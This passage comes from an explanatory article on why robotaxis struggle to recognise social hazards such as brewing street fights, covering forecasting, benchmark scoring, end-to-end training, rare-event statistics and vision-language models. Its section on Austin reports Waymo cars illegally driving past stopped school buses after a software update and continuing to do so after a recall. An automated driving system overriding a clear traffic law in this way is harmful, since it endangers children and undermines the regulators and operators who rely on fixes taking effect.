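
### Prediction forecasts where each man will be

The prediction stage forecasts where the boxes will go. Some forecasting tasks built on Waymo's public data cover the next 8 seconds, according to Weights & Biases' *The Waymo Open Dataset*. At 40 kilometres an hour, the robotaxi would travel about 90 metres in that time, so the forecast would span the whole encounter.

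The men are standing still, and the most likely forecast is that they will stay there. A good model would also assign some probability to other outcomes, such as one of them stepping backwards into the road. If that probability is high enough, the car will slow down or move over, as it would for anyone standing near the kerb. So the car can drive cautiously around a fight without recognising one. But this caution would only guard against hitting somebody, because a forecast of people's paths does not include a punch thrown on the pavement or a bottle thrown at the windscreen.

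A human driver would take the oncoming car's retreat as a warning. In a forecast of positions, however, a car that reverses away only leaves more empty road, which makes it easier for the driverless car to carry on.

Researchers have worked on "social" driving for years, but they usually mean something narrower than recognising social danger. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) adopt a definition in which road users interact when they may soon want the same piece of road. That covers two cars merging, but not two groups of men who aren't competing for space on the road. The review also leaves out pedestrians. In *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018) complained that most methods treated pedestrians as rigid moving objects rather than social beings. They also foresaw that people might step in front of driverless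 cars to interfere with them.

A 2025 review by Dong, van Arem and Farah, *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, found that earlier work on how driverless cars should drive had put safety, efficiency, comfort and energy use first. Work on fitting in with other people's expectations was still sparse. The review's examples of where those expectations matter are roundabouts, merging lanes and junctions without signals.

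### Planning scores the clear lane highly

Planning compares possible paths and picks one. Companies don't publish their scoring rules, but many researchers use a public benchmark called NAVSIM, which replays recorded traffic and gives each planned path a mark. *ReactDrive* (2026), a paper on a new driving model, gives the standard formula for one scene:

Score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5 × *TTC* + 5 × *EP* + 2 × *C*) / 12

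Every term runs from 0 to 1:

- *NC* is for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault.
- *DAC* is for staying on the drivable part of the road.
- *TTC* is for keeping enough time in hand before any possible collision.
- *EP* is for progress along the route.
- *C* is for comfort, meaning no harsh braking or turning.

A path that scores zero on either *NC* or *DAC* scores zero overall, because those two terms multiply everything else. Among the other three terms, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

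If the car carries on down the night street at 40 kilometres an hour, it hits nothing, stays on the road, makes full progress and drives perfectly smoothly. It scores 1, or 100 on the scale researchers usually report. The benchmark covers only the next 4 seconds, according to *FPD-Drive* (2026). The car travels about 45 metres in that time, so the scored path ends 15 metres short of the men.

If the car brakes gently from the start, losing 2 metres per second of speed every second, it covers about 29 metres in the same 4 seconds. *MORE* (2026) explains that the benchmark measures progress against what a reference planner could safely achieve. If the reference planner would have carried on at full speed, the cautious car's progress is 29 / 45, or 0.64, and its score is (5 + 3.2 + 2) / 12, or about 85 out of 100. The car loses points for caution that a sensible human driver would show.

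The collision terms in the score don't capture this danger. As *MORE* describes it, the time-to-collision check assumes constant speed and direction, so it doesn't treat men who are standing still as a threat. In *FPD-Drive*, only collisions for which the car is responsible count against the car. If a man ran up to the stopped car and hit it, the score would presumably stay the same.

A newer version of the benchmark adds terms for driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and smoothness. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) gives its formula, under which the cautious path scores about 89 and the fast one still scores 100. Making a U-turn across an oncoming lane could halve the car's score. *CodeWAM* (2026) reports that a car gets only half marks for driving direction if it travels between 2 and 6 metres in an oncoming lane within a second, and that this mark multiplies the whole score. A car turning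 at 15 kilometres an hour would cover about 4 metres in that time. *MORE* reports that the benchmark drops a penalty if the human driver in the original recording broke the same rule. This would excuse a U-turn where the human driver had also turned round, but the car would get no credit for noticing the danger.

NAVSIM is a research tool, and robotaxi companies may not grade their cars in the same way. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo researchers, argues that NAVSIM's emphasis on progress and comfort may be inadequate in dangerous situations, and that a car sometimes has good reason to leave the road. The paper presents an alternative built from 4,021 clips of unusual driving. For some of the clips, expert raters marked three possible 5-second paths out of 10, and a planner's score depends on how close it comes to the paths they liked. A rater who saw a fight starting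 could mark down the path that went past it, so this method can reward judgement that nobody has written into a formula. However, none of the dataset's 11 categories is for fights or disorder. Such a clip would have to go under "Pedestrians", "Others" or "Spotlight", which is for difficult scenes that people picked by hand.

It would be easy to add a term to the planner that penalises paths leading towards a fight. But the term would need a numerical estimate of how likely a fight is and where, which perception as described above doesn't produce.

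### The time available

The robotaxi's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 25 miles an hour (11.2 metres per second), braking gently at 2 metres per second squared, it stops in about 31 metres.

The men are 60 metres ahead. If the car may stop level with them, it can travel another 29 metres before it has to brake, which gives it about 2.6 seconds to decide. But stopping beside a fight is little better than driving past it. If the car has to stop 20 metres short, it has only 9 metres, or about 0.8 seconds. The figure of two seconds for a human driver in the same position is based on firmer braking, at about 3.5 metres per second squared. The car can brake that hard too, but this is less comfortable and increases the risk from any vehicle close behind.

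A camera taking ten pictures a second gets eight frames in 0.8 seconds. Those frames are plenty for detecting the men, but they cover too little time to show whether the one with the bat is stepping forward or backing off.

Slowing down before it is sure gives the car more time, as it does a human driver. If the car starts braking gently as soon as something looks odd, and eases off at 20 kilometres an hour, it takes 2.8 seconds to slow down. It then takes another 1.6 seconds to cover the 9 spare metres, so it has about 4.4 seconds before it must commit to stopping, instead of 0.8. The software would need a measure of mild suspicion, enough to slow the car but not enough to make it turn round. A score that counts slowing down on a clear road as lost progress discourages this.

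### Systems that learn the whole task

The leading companies no longer depend on a fixed list of labels. They train their systems "end to end", so when the final driving path is wrong, training adjusts every part of the network, including the part that handles the sensor data. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve have all moved towards this approach. Tesla and Wayve describe a single network, while Waymo keeps a few large parts but trains them together.

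According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the part of its system that handles individual objects still separates out each pedestrian, but it also passes on "embeddings", long lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns on its own in training. Understanding AI suggests that a pedestrian's numbers might capture the position of the head, arms and legs. So a Waymo's perception of the man with the bat is no longer limited to a box marked "pedestrian". A second part of the system, a vision-language model, processes the scene as a whole.

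A good argument for this approach is that nobody can write down a complete rule for when a street looks wrong, but drivers act on that judgement every day, and a network can learn from what they do. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, said that the company gave up its older modular approach partly because "codifying human values was really difficult". According to Teslarati, he claims that the new network can learn subtle value judgements from real driving. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, likewise told Understanding AI that nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs.

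But a network keeps only the information that helps it in training. In the simplest kind of training, the network is given a recorded scene, predicts what the driver did next, and is adjusted if the prediction was wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 clips of men standing beside a road at night. In 999 of them the driver goes past, and in one the driver turns round. A network that always predicts going past will be right 99.9 per cent of the time without using the men's posture. Training on the remaining clip does adjust the network, but the recording doesn't include the driver's reason, so the network might link the turn to the bat, to the reversing car or to a side street that happened to be there.

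Waymo also uses reinforcement learning, in which the software drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties. This could teach a car to avoid fights even if it had few examples from human drivers. The simulator would need to include people who fight, and something would have to penalise the car for driving up to them. Waymo's grading software, the Critic, checks for problems ranging from unsafe driving and breaches of traffic law to jerky turns and uncomfortable braking, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The safety checks could cover steering clear of a brawl, but the company doesn't say whether they do.

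End-to-end systems are also harder to check. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car can't start over after a mistake. Waymo therefore has a separate layer of software that checks every path the main system proposes against the limits of physics and the traffic laws, and blocks any path that risks a collision. On the night street, driving on would pass all of these checks as Waymo describes them.

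Waymo recognises that a clear lane can be dangerous. Its 2025 account gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road that still has room to pass, where the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. The 2026 account mentions a police officer giving hand signals at a crash. Neither account mentions a fight, a drawn gun or a hostile crowd, or explains how strong a signal from this model must be for the car to avoid an open lane. A Waymo slide from 2026 lists the system's outputs as driving actions, "agent predictions" and "other predictions", but the last term is too vague to show what it covers. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert", but Understanding AI could find no detailed description of it.

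A Waymo's network may therefore already have some internal pattern that responds to people preparing to fight. If so, the pattern had too little influence on the driving, or appeared too late, when a Waymo turned into the arrest scene in Los Angeles.

### The family at the kerb

The best-known study of how driverless cars cope with other people's signals is more than three years old. Barry Brown, of the universities of Copenhagen and Stockholm, and two colleagues analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, most of it filmed by enthusiasts riding in the cars. They studied the sequences closely instead of counting events across a large sample.

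University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a clip of a family of four waiting to cross a residential street where there is no crossing. The car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat winds down the window and shouts an apology.

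The car had evidently detected the family, since it stopped for them. It then failed to respond to the wave, and the family took its long stop as an offer to let them cross. Brown's team found that trouble over who should give way was the main problem in the videos. In the follow-up article *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024) argued that road users also make and accept offers, show urgency and ask for things through the way they move. A car's stop therefore communicates something to other road users even when it isn't meant to.

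YouTube enthusiasts are more likely to post the awkward moments, so the study can't show how often this happened, even in 2023. The technology has also changed a great deal since then. Waymo has described moving to end-to-end training and using a vision-language model to interpret gestures. Either change might have helped with the wave, but there is no matching study of the current cars to show whether it did. In November 2026 a Waymo tried to get past the police traffic break, which suggests that the cars still sometimes miss the meaning of other people's movements.

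### Following the other drivers

A car that can't understand a scene might still learn from drivers who can. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, proposed that if all the human drivers nearby are doing the same thing, the driverless car should probably do it too. For example, if they all swerve at the same spot, the car should swerve as well, even if it doesn't know why.

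The difficulty is deciding whom to copy, and in what. A car that copied everything would never reach its own destination. Landolfi and Dragan's answer was to measure how closely the other drivers agree. At each moment their program looks at several features of the other cars' movements, such as how far they have moved and how much they have turned. It does this for three groups: cars that have passed through the spot where the driverless car now is, cars in its lane, and all the cars nearby. It then chooses the path with the highest value of:

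*R* = *D* − *β* × (sum of *d* / *σ*² over every feature and group)

*D* is the ordinary reward for driving well, which includes staying in lane and not hitting anything. For each feature, *d* measures how far the car's planned movement is from the group's average, and *σ*² is the variance, which measures how much the group's members differ from one another. *β* is the weight given to fitting in with the group, which the researchers set to 1.

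Dividing by the variance makes the car follow other drivers when they agree and more or less ignore them when they don't. As a made-up example, suppose three cars ahead have moved 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 metres to the left. Their variance is 0.01, so if *d* is the squared difference, a path one metre away from their average gets a penalty of 1 / 0.01, or 100 points. If the three cars had instead moved 3 metres left, not at all and 3 metres right, the variance would be 9 and the penalty for the same deviation would be about 0.1 points.

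Landolfi and Dragan tried this in a simple simulator, in four situations:

| Situation | Ordinary car | Car that follows others |
|---|---|---|
| A stalled car that the software can't detect | Crashes | Swerves with the others |
| An ambulance, with no rule about making way | Fails to make way | Moves over with the others |
| Everyone is slightly over the speed limit | Keeps to the limit | Speeds up, but not fully |
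| The three cars ahead leave the motorway | Stays on its route | Takes the wrong exit |

In further tests, the program ignored drivers who were all behaving differently. When the drivers shared a speed but not a direction, it matched only their speed. But when the researchers added enough random variation to the other cars' swerves, the program could not detect the pattern, and the car crashed.

The researchers also showed people videos of the two cars. Even when the clip of the crash was left out, 83 per cent said they would rather ride in the car that followed others, although it had taken a wrong exit. The published statistics imply that only about a dozen people took part, so this is only weak evidence that passengers would put up with such mistakes.

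The simulator also made the task easier by giving the program perfect information about every other car, and the researchers chose *β* to make the effect easy to see. They warned that a program given enough features will always find something to follow.

For social hazards, the method does not help on an empty street, and it fails when all the other drivers are wrong. Waymo said that other vehicles were travelling through the same open area as its car during the Los Angeles arrest, so this method might have made a robotaxi more likely to follow them in.

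The night street has only one other driver, and a single car has no meaningful variance. Even if three oncoming cars all reversed, copying them could be a mistake. They would be backing away from the men, in the same direction the robotaxi is already travelling. A program that matched their direction would take the robotaxi straight to the fight. A human driver asks what the other driver is trying to get away from instead of copying the movement.

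Landolfi and Dragan considered having the car treat other drivers' behaviour as evidence of something it hadn't detected. They set the idea aside because the car would need a list of possible explanations, and they doubted that anyone could make the list long enough. For the night street, the single vague explanation that something ahead is worth avoiding might be enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that this is true of 1 street in 1,000, that an oncoming driver turns back on 30 per cent of such streets, and that drivers turn back for other reasons on 0.5 per cent of the rest. One car turning back would raise the probability of danger from 0.1 per cent to about 6 per cent, enough to justify slowing down. A second would raise it to about 78 per cent.

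That second figure assumes that the two drivers decided independently. If the second driver turned back only because the first did, their turning back adds little evidence. A street full of robotaxis running the same software also adds little evidence beyond the first one, since they are likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

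## Why does more driving data not close the gap?

A fleet can drive past many fights without learning to avoid them. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they must pass plenty of quarrels and some fights. More driving does help, as the crash record suggests, but it may not give a network enough examples of drivers turning away from trouble.

### Ordinary things in new combinations

An edge case is any situation that the training data lacks or barely covers. Koopman therefore argues that any mistake by a car in working order is a sign of an edge case. This means a company can't excuse a mistake by calling it an edge case. The federal road-safety regulator also doesn't accept the label for emergency scenes.

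He pictures training data as clusters of points, with dry roads in one cluster and wet roads in another. A damp road without puddles falls in the gap between them, and the software may treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road is an outlier, far from both clusters, so the software has no basis for a response. More data can fix either problem once engineers have noticed it.

Koopman's harder cases each consist of a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which appear in any decent set of training data. In one, a person rests a hand on a stop sign that is fixed in the ground. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. In the other, a road worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The right response depends on whether the pole is fixed, which the car may have to work out from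 a high-visibility jacket or from where the pole stands.

| Kind of edge case | Koopman's example | A version with a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between clusters | A damp road | A group too dense for a busy crossing and too thin for a street party |
| Outlier | A frozen or flooded road | People setting fire to a car |
| New combination | A hand-held stop sign | Cheering, fireworks and hands on the bonnet |

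Combinations of events cause the most trouble with crowds. Suppose people fill the road ahead, some waving flags and shouting, and somebody slaps the car's bonnet as a firework goes off. They could be football fans, protesters or people about to attack the car. The car can wait or creep forward among fans, but it may do better to turn back from a march, and it should get away from an attack while there is still a gap. A human driver would look at whether people are facing the car or each other, and whether they make room when it edges forward. Even then, a crowd's behaviour can change within minutes. The crowd that burned a Waymo in Chinatown in 2024 had gathered to celebrate the Lunar New Year.

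The number of possible scenes also doubles with each yes-or-no detail, such as whether it is dark or whether anyone is running, so seventeen details make 131,072 scenes. Most of these differences wouldn't change how a car should drive, and a good network treats similar scenes alike. But nobody can list in advance the combinations that do matter.

### The long tail in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 kinds of rare scene and that a car meets each kind once per 100 million miles on average. It would then meet a rare scene of some kind about once every 1,000 miles. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. At that rate, the fleet would meet about 2,000 rare scenes a week.

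If a particular kind of scene occurs at random, on average once every 100 million miles, the chance that the fleet has never met it after *M* miles is *e* to the power of −*M* / 100 million.

| Miles driven | Share of the 100,000 kinds never met |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 90% |
| 100 million | 37% |
| 271 million, Waymo's total to June 2026 | 7% |
| 1 billion | 0.005%, or about 5 kinds |

The encouraging results in the last two rows depend on the assumption that every kind of scene is equally rare. If there were instead 10 million kinds, each occurring once per 10 billion miles, the fleet would still meet a rare scene every 1,000 miles, so its engineers would notice no difference from week to week. But after a billion miles it would have met only 10 per cent of the kinds.

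Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Koopman believes the tail is very heavy and that training will not solve the problem in the foreseeable future. He compares such training to studying a million Powerball tickets, which would probably not include a jackpot.

A car may still be able to handle a situation it has never seen, as people do. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-car company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case is like playing Pokémon and "doesn't work very well". He argues that a 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons has seen very little but can reason about new situations. Olson has a motive for playing down the value of mileage, since his company has far fewer cars than Waymo, but his comparison with the teenager is fair.

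### The curse of rarity

A scene can still be hard to learn from after the fleet has encountered it. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that dangerous events are so rare that ordinary driving obscures the little information the data holds about them. They consider this a bigger problem than the shape of the tail. They write that ordinary examples often outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for lopsided data can only handle ratios below about a thousand to one.

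Their mathematical argument concerns how a network learns. For each clip in a batch, the training program calculates how the network should change to do better on that clip. It then averages these changes and applies the result. Let *p* be the share of clips that show the rare event. Liu and Feng assume that the changes from ordinary clips average out to zero, and that each one is about as large as a change from a rare clip. Under those assumptions:

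Variance of the average over all clips ≥ (1 / *p*) × variance when only the rare clips count

If one clip in 100,000 shows a dangerous street, the variance of each training step is at least 100,000 times larger than it needs to be. The typical random error is the square root of the variance, so it is more than 300 times larger. The ordinary clips add nothing useful on average, but they change the network at random, and these changes swamp what it could learn from the rare clip.

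The real penalty is probably smaller. Clips of harmless groups help a network learn what harmless looks like. Liu and Feng justify their second assumption by noting that networks usually start from random settings. Some newer driving models, however, start from an AI model that has already learned a lot from other material.

Serious crashes are very rare too, yet Waymo's cars have far fewer of them than human drivers do. So companies can make cars handle rare events safely, at least when those events are collisions. One likely reason is that collisions are easy to measure. A program can search millions of miles of driving data for moments when two paths almost met, and a simulator can detect when two vehicles touch. Liu and Feng suggest training only on dangerous moments, and they used measurements like these to find such moments in their own work on safety testing. A program has no comparable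 measurement for finding a quarrel on the pavement.

### How Waymo searches for rare scenes

Companies already discard most of their data. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1 per cent of what its fleet records is helpful, according to Tech Brew.

Xu and colleagues tested the method behind WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of unusual driving, on logs covering 6,391,012 miles. Automatic rules and an AI model picked out 6,888 of those miles, or about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers then kept roughly 30 per cent of those, which left about one mile in 3,000. The invented rate of one rare scene per 1,000 miles is therefore at least plausible.

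The dataset has no category for fights or disorder, and the detailed criteria for its existing categories barely cover them. The nearest criterion covers pedestrians "performing unsafe maneuvers specific to the autonomous vehicle", which might include a man who blocks the car on purpose. Another covers emergency vehicles that block the road, but only because of accidents or construction. For the "Spotlight" category, Waymo used Google's Gemini model to search for unusual objects. This search could presumably find baseball bats, but most of them would be carried by people going to a game rather than used in a fight.

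The automatic rules rely on labels that Waymo's software has added to the logs, including its detections and forecasts. They can find a pedestrian who steps in front of the car. They will tend to miss two groups about to fight on the pavement, because the labels record each man's position but not the quarrel. Waymo may have better search tools that it hasn't described, but any company that uses its existing software to look for what that software misses will have this problem.

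Adding rare clips to the training data slightly improved one of Waymo's experimental models. Its average score on similarly rare scenes rose from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10. Adding views from more cameras raised it to 7.30, and letting the model try several answers raised it to 7.39. The published training set has only 2,037 clips, so a larger one might have helped more.

### Labelling a fight that may not happen

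Even if the search finds the night street, someone still has to decide how the car should have driven. Waymo instructs raters to watch the whole 20-second clip and choose the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. It also tells them to choose a frame in which the car has already started to react, but no such frame exists if the car drove straight past the men.

Raters score three paths, each of which starts with 10 points. A path loses 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or for inefficiency, which includes over-reacting to people who are far away or irrelevant. A rater who expects a fight might give 8 to the path that carries on and 10 to the path that slows down. A rater who sees friends arguing might give 10 to carrying on and 9 to slowing down. Carrying on then averages 9 and slowing down averages 9.5, so the raters' disagreement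 about whether anyone is in danger is reduced to a half-point difference between the paths.

More raters would make the average steadier but wouldn't make it correct, because the recording usually ends too soon to show what happened. The robotaxi passes the men within a few seconds and its cameras lose sight of them, so nobody at the company finds out whether the man swung the bat. The security cameras in Troscianko's study stayed in place, so his team knew which clips had ended in violence. A company could check police records, but these leave out unreported fights.

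Knowing the outcome wouldn't tell annotators how to label a clip either. If such a street turns violent one time in ten, a car should avoid it, but nine in ten recordings will show no violence. The label should be the probability of violence, which can't be determined from a single clip. Hurried annotators could also mistake an umbrella for a weapon more often when a Black man is holding it, as people mistook tools for guns in Payne's experiments, and the network would learn to repeat their mistakes.

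### One real alarm in 112

Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms, for the same reason that a nervous driver does. These figures are also invented. Suppose that one street passage in 100,000 is truly dangerous, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also goes off on 0.1 per cent of the safe ones. In 10 million passages:

- 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 90 of them.
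- About 9,999,900 are safe, and the detector goes off on about 10,000 of them.
- It raises about 10,090 alarms in all, so about one in 112 is real.

For half of its alarms to be real, the detector could give a false alarm on only about one in 110,000 safe passages. Measuring an error rate that low would take millions of passages with checked outcomes.

If a trip includes 50 such passages, about one trip in 20 will have a false alarm. How much that matters depends on how the car responds. Passengers would hardly notice if it slowed down for a few seconds. If it turned round or called for help every time, Waymo's 15 million trips in 2025 would have produced about 750,000 unnecessary detours or calls.

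Slowing down also gives the detector time to check again. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real dangers and only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice the errors would not be independent, since friends who looked like brawlers at 60 metres may still look like brawlers at 40. But two checks should still be more accurate than one, which strengthens the case for slowing down on mild suspicion.

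The same arithmetic applies to the annotators. If they review every passage with these error rates, only one in 112 of the clips they mark as dangerous will actually show danger, so the network will learn what danger looks like mainly from mislabelled clips.

### Simulated fights

If real fights are rare and hard to label, a company can try to make artificial ones. One way is to use a generative world model, an AI model that learns from recordings how scenes look and change and can then produce new ones. In driving, it generates what the car's sensors would pick up as the car moves through an invented street. According to Tech Brew, companies already simulate scenes such as dangerous weather and broken traffic equipment.

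This has advantages for social hazards. Engineers could produce the night street a thousand times and change one detail at a time, such as replacing the bat with an umbrella or removing the car that reverses away. They would know how each scene ended because they had chosen the ending. The car could also try turning round, stopping short or driving on, and training could reward whichever worked best.

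A simulated fight is useful only if it resembles a real one. A model trained mostly on driving logs has few examples of fights to learn from. One that learned about fights from films and online videos may reproduce the habits of actors and the kinds of violence that people like to share. Its simulated men might always shout before they throw a punch, and a car trained on them would learn to wait for the shout. It is even harder to know how people would respond to the car. A real crowd might part for a robotaxi that edges forward or take this as a provocation, and a company has few recordings to check the simulation against.

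Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulations can mislead developers by making a car look safer or less safe than it is. Koopman expects generated data to help with some new combinations of ordinary things, but he bets that it won't be enough. A fair test would be to train a detector on simulated fights and then try it on real security footage with known endings, the kind of footage Troscianko used to test people.

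Simulation also distorts how common danger is. Suppose half the training scenes are dangerous and the detector has the error rates given above. In simulation, 99.9 per cent of its alarms will be correct. On real streets, if one passage in 100,000 is dangerous, one alarm in 112 will be correct. Engineers can adjust for this if they know the real rate of danger, but nobody has measured it.

### School buses in Austin

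School buses are a much easier problem for driverless cars than crowds. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop-sign arm. In Austin, cameras on the buses also record who drives past. If data and retraining can correct a car's misreading of any social situation, they should be able to correct this one.

Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars detected the buses and slowed or stopped for them, but the software sometimes misinterpreted what the buses were doing. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as an obstruction, and the car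 drove on to clear the road. The filing covered 3,067 cars and listed 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

Waymo updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It believed they now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The city's school district, Austin ISD, had by then counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. It complained that five of them came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update.

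Waymo then worked with the district, testing its software on the district's buses in December. It told The Independent that the two had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" and that its cars had improved. But by mid-January the district's count of violations had reached 24, as Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Violations had become less frequent, though the Christmas holidays must account for some of the drop.

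The software was only partly to blame for one of the January violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, reports that an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus on 12 January. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and according to School Bus Fleet, human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of such violations that the district reported in the 2025–26 school year. Still, the Waymo's software could not determine whether the bus's red lights were on, even though they were strobing and the car had stopped in front of them.

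In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This could partly reflect the longer period after the update, since the first known incident came only eight weeks before the update was finished and almost a year had passed since. Outsiders can't compare the incident rates before and after because the regulator is keeping the totals confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, but that period includes the summer holidays.

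The update and the extra data did not end the problem quickly. Koopman cites the Austin case as evidence that retraining may fail to fix a fault. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes it easier to produce sophisticated behaviour but harder to remove unwanted behaviour. In its filing, Waymo instead attributes the original fault to a conflict between two things it wanted the cars to do, and it doesn't explain the later violations. Koopman's theory may be right, but the public evidence isn't enough to confirm it.

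### Learning as a fleet

The best argument for relying on data is that a robotaxi company can study one incident and change every car. When a taxi driver has trouble on a street one night, other drivers hear about it by chance, if at all. Waymo put its school-bus update on more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, faster than any driving school could retrain that many people.

But mistakes spread in the same way, whereas human drivers don't all pick up a bad habit at the same time. The August release that caused the school-bus fault reached most of the fleet by mid-September, and cars that had waited for buses began to drive past them.

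A fast update also depends on having a fix to send. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because a car on a higher-speed road might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Another recall concerned cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. NHTSA's notices described the full remedy for each problem as still under development. Waymo meanwhile restricted where or in what weather its cars could drive. This was sensible, but it did not make the cars able to handle floods or construction zones.

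A fleet can also learn only from incidents that somebody notices. In Austin, bus cameras filmed the violations and the school district counted them. Fulop and Watson complained about the attacks on their cars. But if a robotaxi passes two groups of men a minute before a fight starts, the company will record an uneventful trip, and training on that trip will teach the network that driving past was correct.

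Even with good records, Waymo's cars took about six months after the first known incident to stop getting citations, if the company is right about them. Waymo also had a clear law, standard signals and repeated chances to see the same mistake, none of which it would have on the night street.

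## Can AI models that reason in language recognise a threatening scene?

A driving dataset may contain no labelled fights, but vision-language models (VLMs) learn from web material that includes many: captioned news photographs of brawls, crime reports that describe how quarrels turned violent, and videos of street fights where commenters argue about who started them. During training, one part of the network turns an image into lists of numbers, and a language model uses those numbers to predict the words that accompany the image. The network predicts a caption such as "fans clash outside the stadium" better if it can tell a clash from a queue. A robotaxi company that starts from such a model gets this knowledge without having to record and label fights itself.

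However, the web covers some moments much better than others. Photographers pick the moment when the punch lands, and people write captions afterwards, knowing how it ended. Hardly anyone posts a picture of two groups of men just facing each other, so web data probably helps models least with scenes like the night street.

### An adviser or the driver

Developers use vision-language models (VLMs) in two ways. A VLM can analyse the scene slowly and provide guidance to a faster system that drives the car, or it can produce the driving path itself, as a vision-language-action model (VLA).

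Waymo uses the first arrangement, which it calls "Think Fast and Think Slow" in its 2025 account. It pairs its object-tracking software with a VLM that it trained using Google's Gemini and then trained further on its own driving data. Both parts pass their output to a decoder, which forecasts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

This arrangement limits the damage from a slow or mistaken VLM, because the rest of the system still keeps the car from hitting people. But the decoder may give too little weight to a correct warning about a fight if its training rarely included one.

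Nvidia's Alpamayo models are VLAs that outside researchers can download and test. An Alpamayo model first writes brief reasoning, for example that it should slow down for a pedestrian in its lane. A separate part of the network then generates the path, so even in this VLA the path may not match the reasoning.

In either design, the car must be able to describe the scene, judge whether it is dangerous, and change its path. Most tests cover only one or two of these abilities, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

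### Describing what is happening

General models can describe road scenes better than a model built for driving. *RoadSocial* (Parikh, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) collected 13,200 videos of road events that people around the world had posted on X, and tested 18 models on about 1,200 of them. The models answered questions about what happened, why, and what might follow, and GPT-3.5 marked most of the answers out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o came first with an average of 69.8. Dolphins, the only driving model in the test, came last with 40.8, while general models of about the same size scored between 50 and 63.

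The models were very poor at working out when an event took place in a video. GPT-4o scored 7.8 and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 18.6. Fifteen of the 18 models also scored below 50 on questions about events unrelated to the video, because they tended to describe the event anyway. This would be a serious fault in a driverless car, because software that repeatedly checks for fights will nearly always be checking a peaceful street, and the model could report fights that aren't there. The scores are a little unreliable because AI models drafted the questions and reference answers before experts checked them, so the test partly measures how closely one model agrees with another.

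Hostile driving seems harder for AI models to recognise than congestion. Weng, Gu and Ren (2025), in *Road Rage Reasoning with Vision-language Models (VLMs)*, gave GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-VL 81 dashcam videos of driving likely to anger the person filming. They counted a video as aggressive if another driver repeatedly braked in front of the camera car or repeatedly cut into its lane. GPT-4o recognised three of the 24 aggressive videos (12.5 per cent) and Qwen-VL recognised one (4.2 per cent). GPT-4o recognised 69 per cent of the videos of obstructive driving, which meant heavy traffic, and Qwen-VL recognised 84 per cent.

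Weng and colleagues then replaced the videos with written descriptions based on people's notes about each frame. Both models now picked up 23 of the 24 aggressive cases, although fewer than half of their claims of aggression were correct. So the models could mostly recognise aggression when told what each car did, but they couldn't work that out from the video. Repeated braking takes several seconds to become apparent, as does a man edging towards another while his friends try to hold him back.

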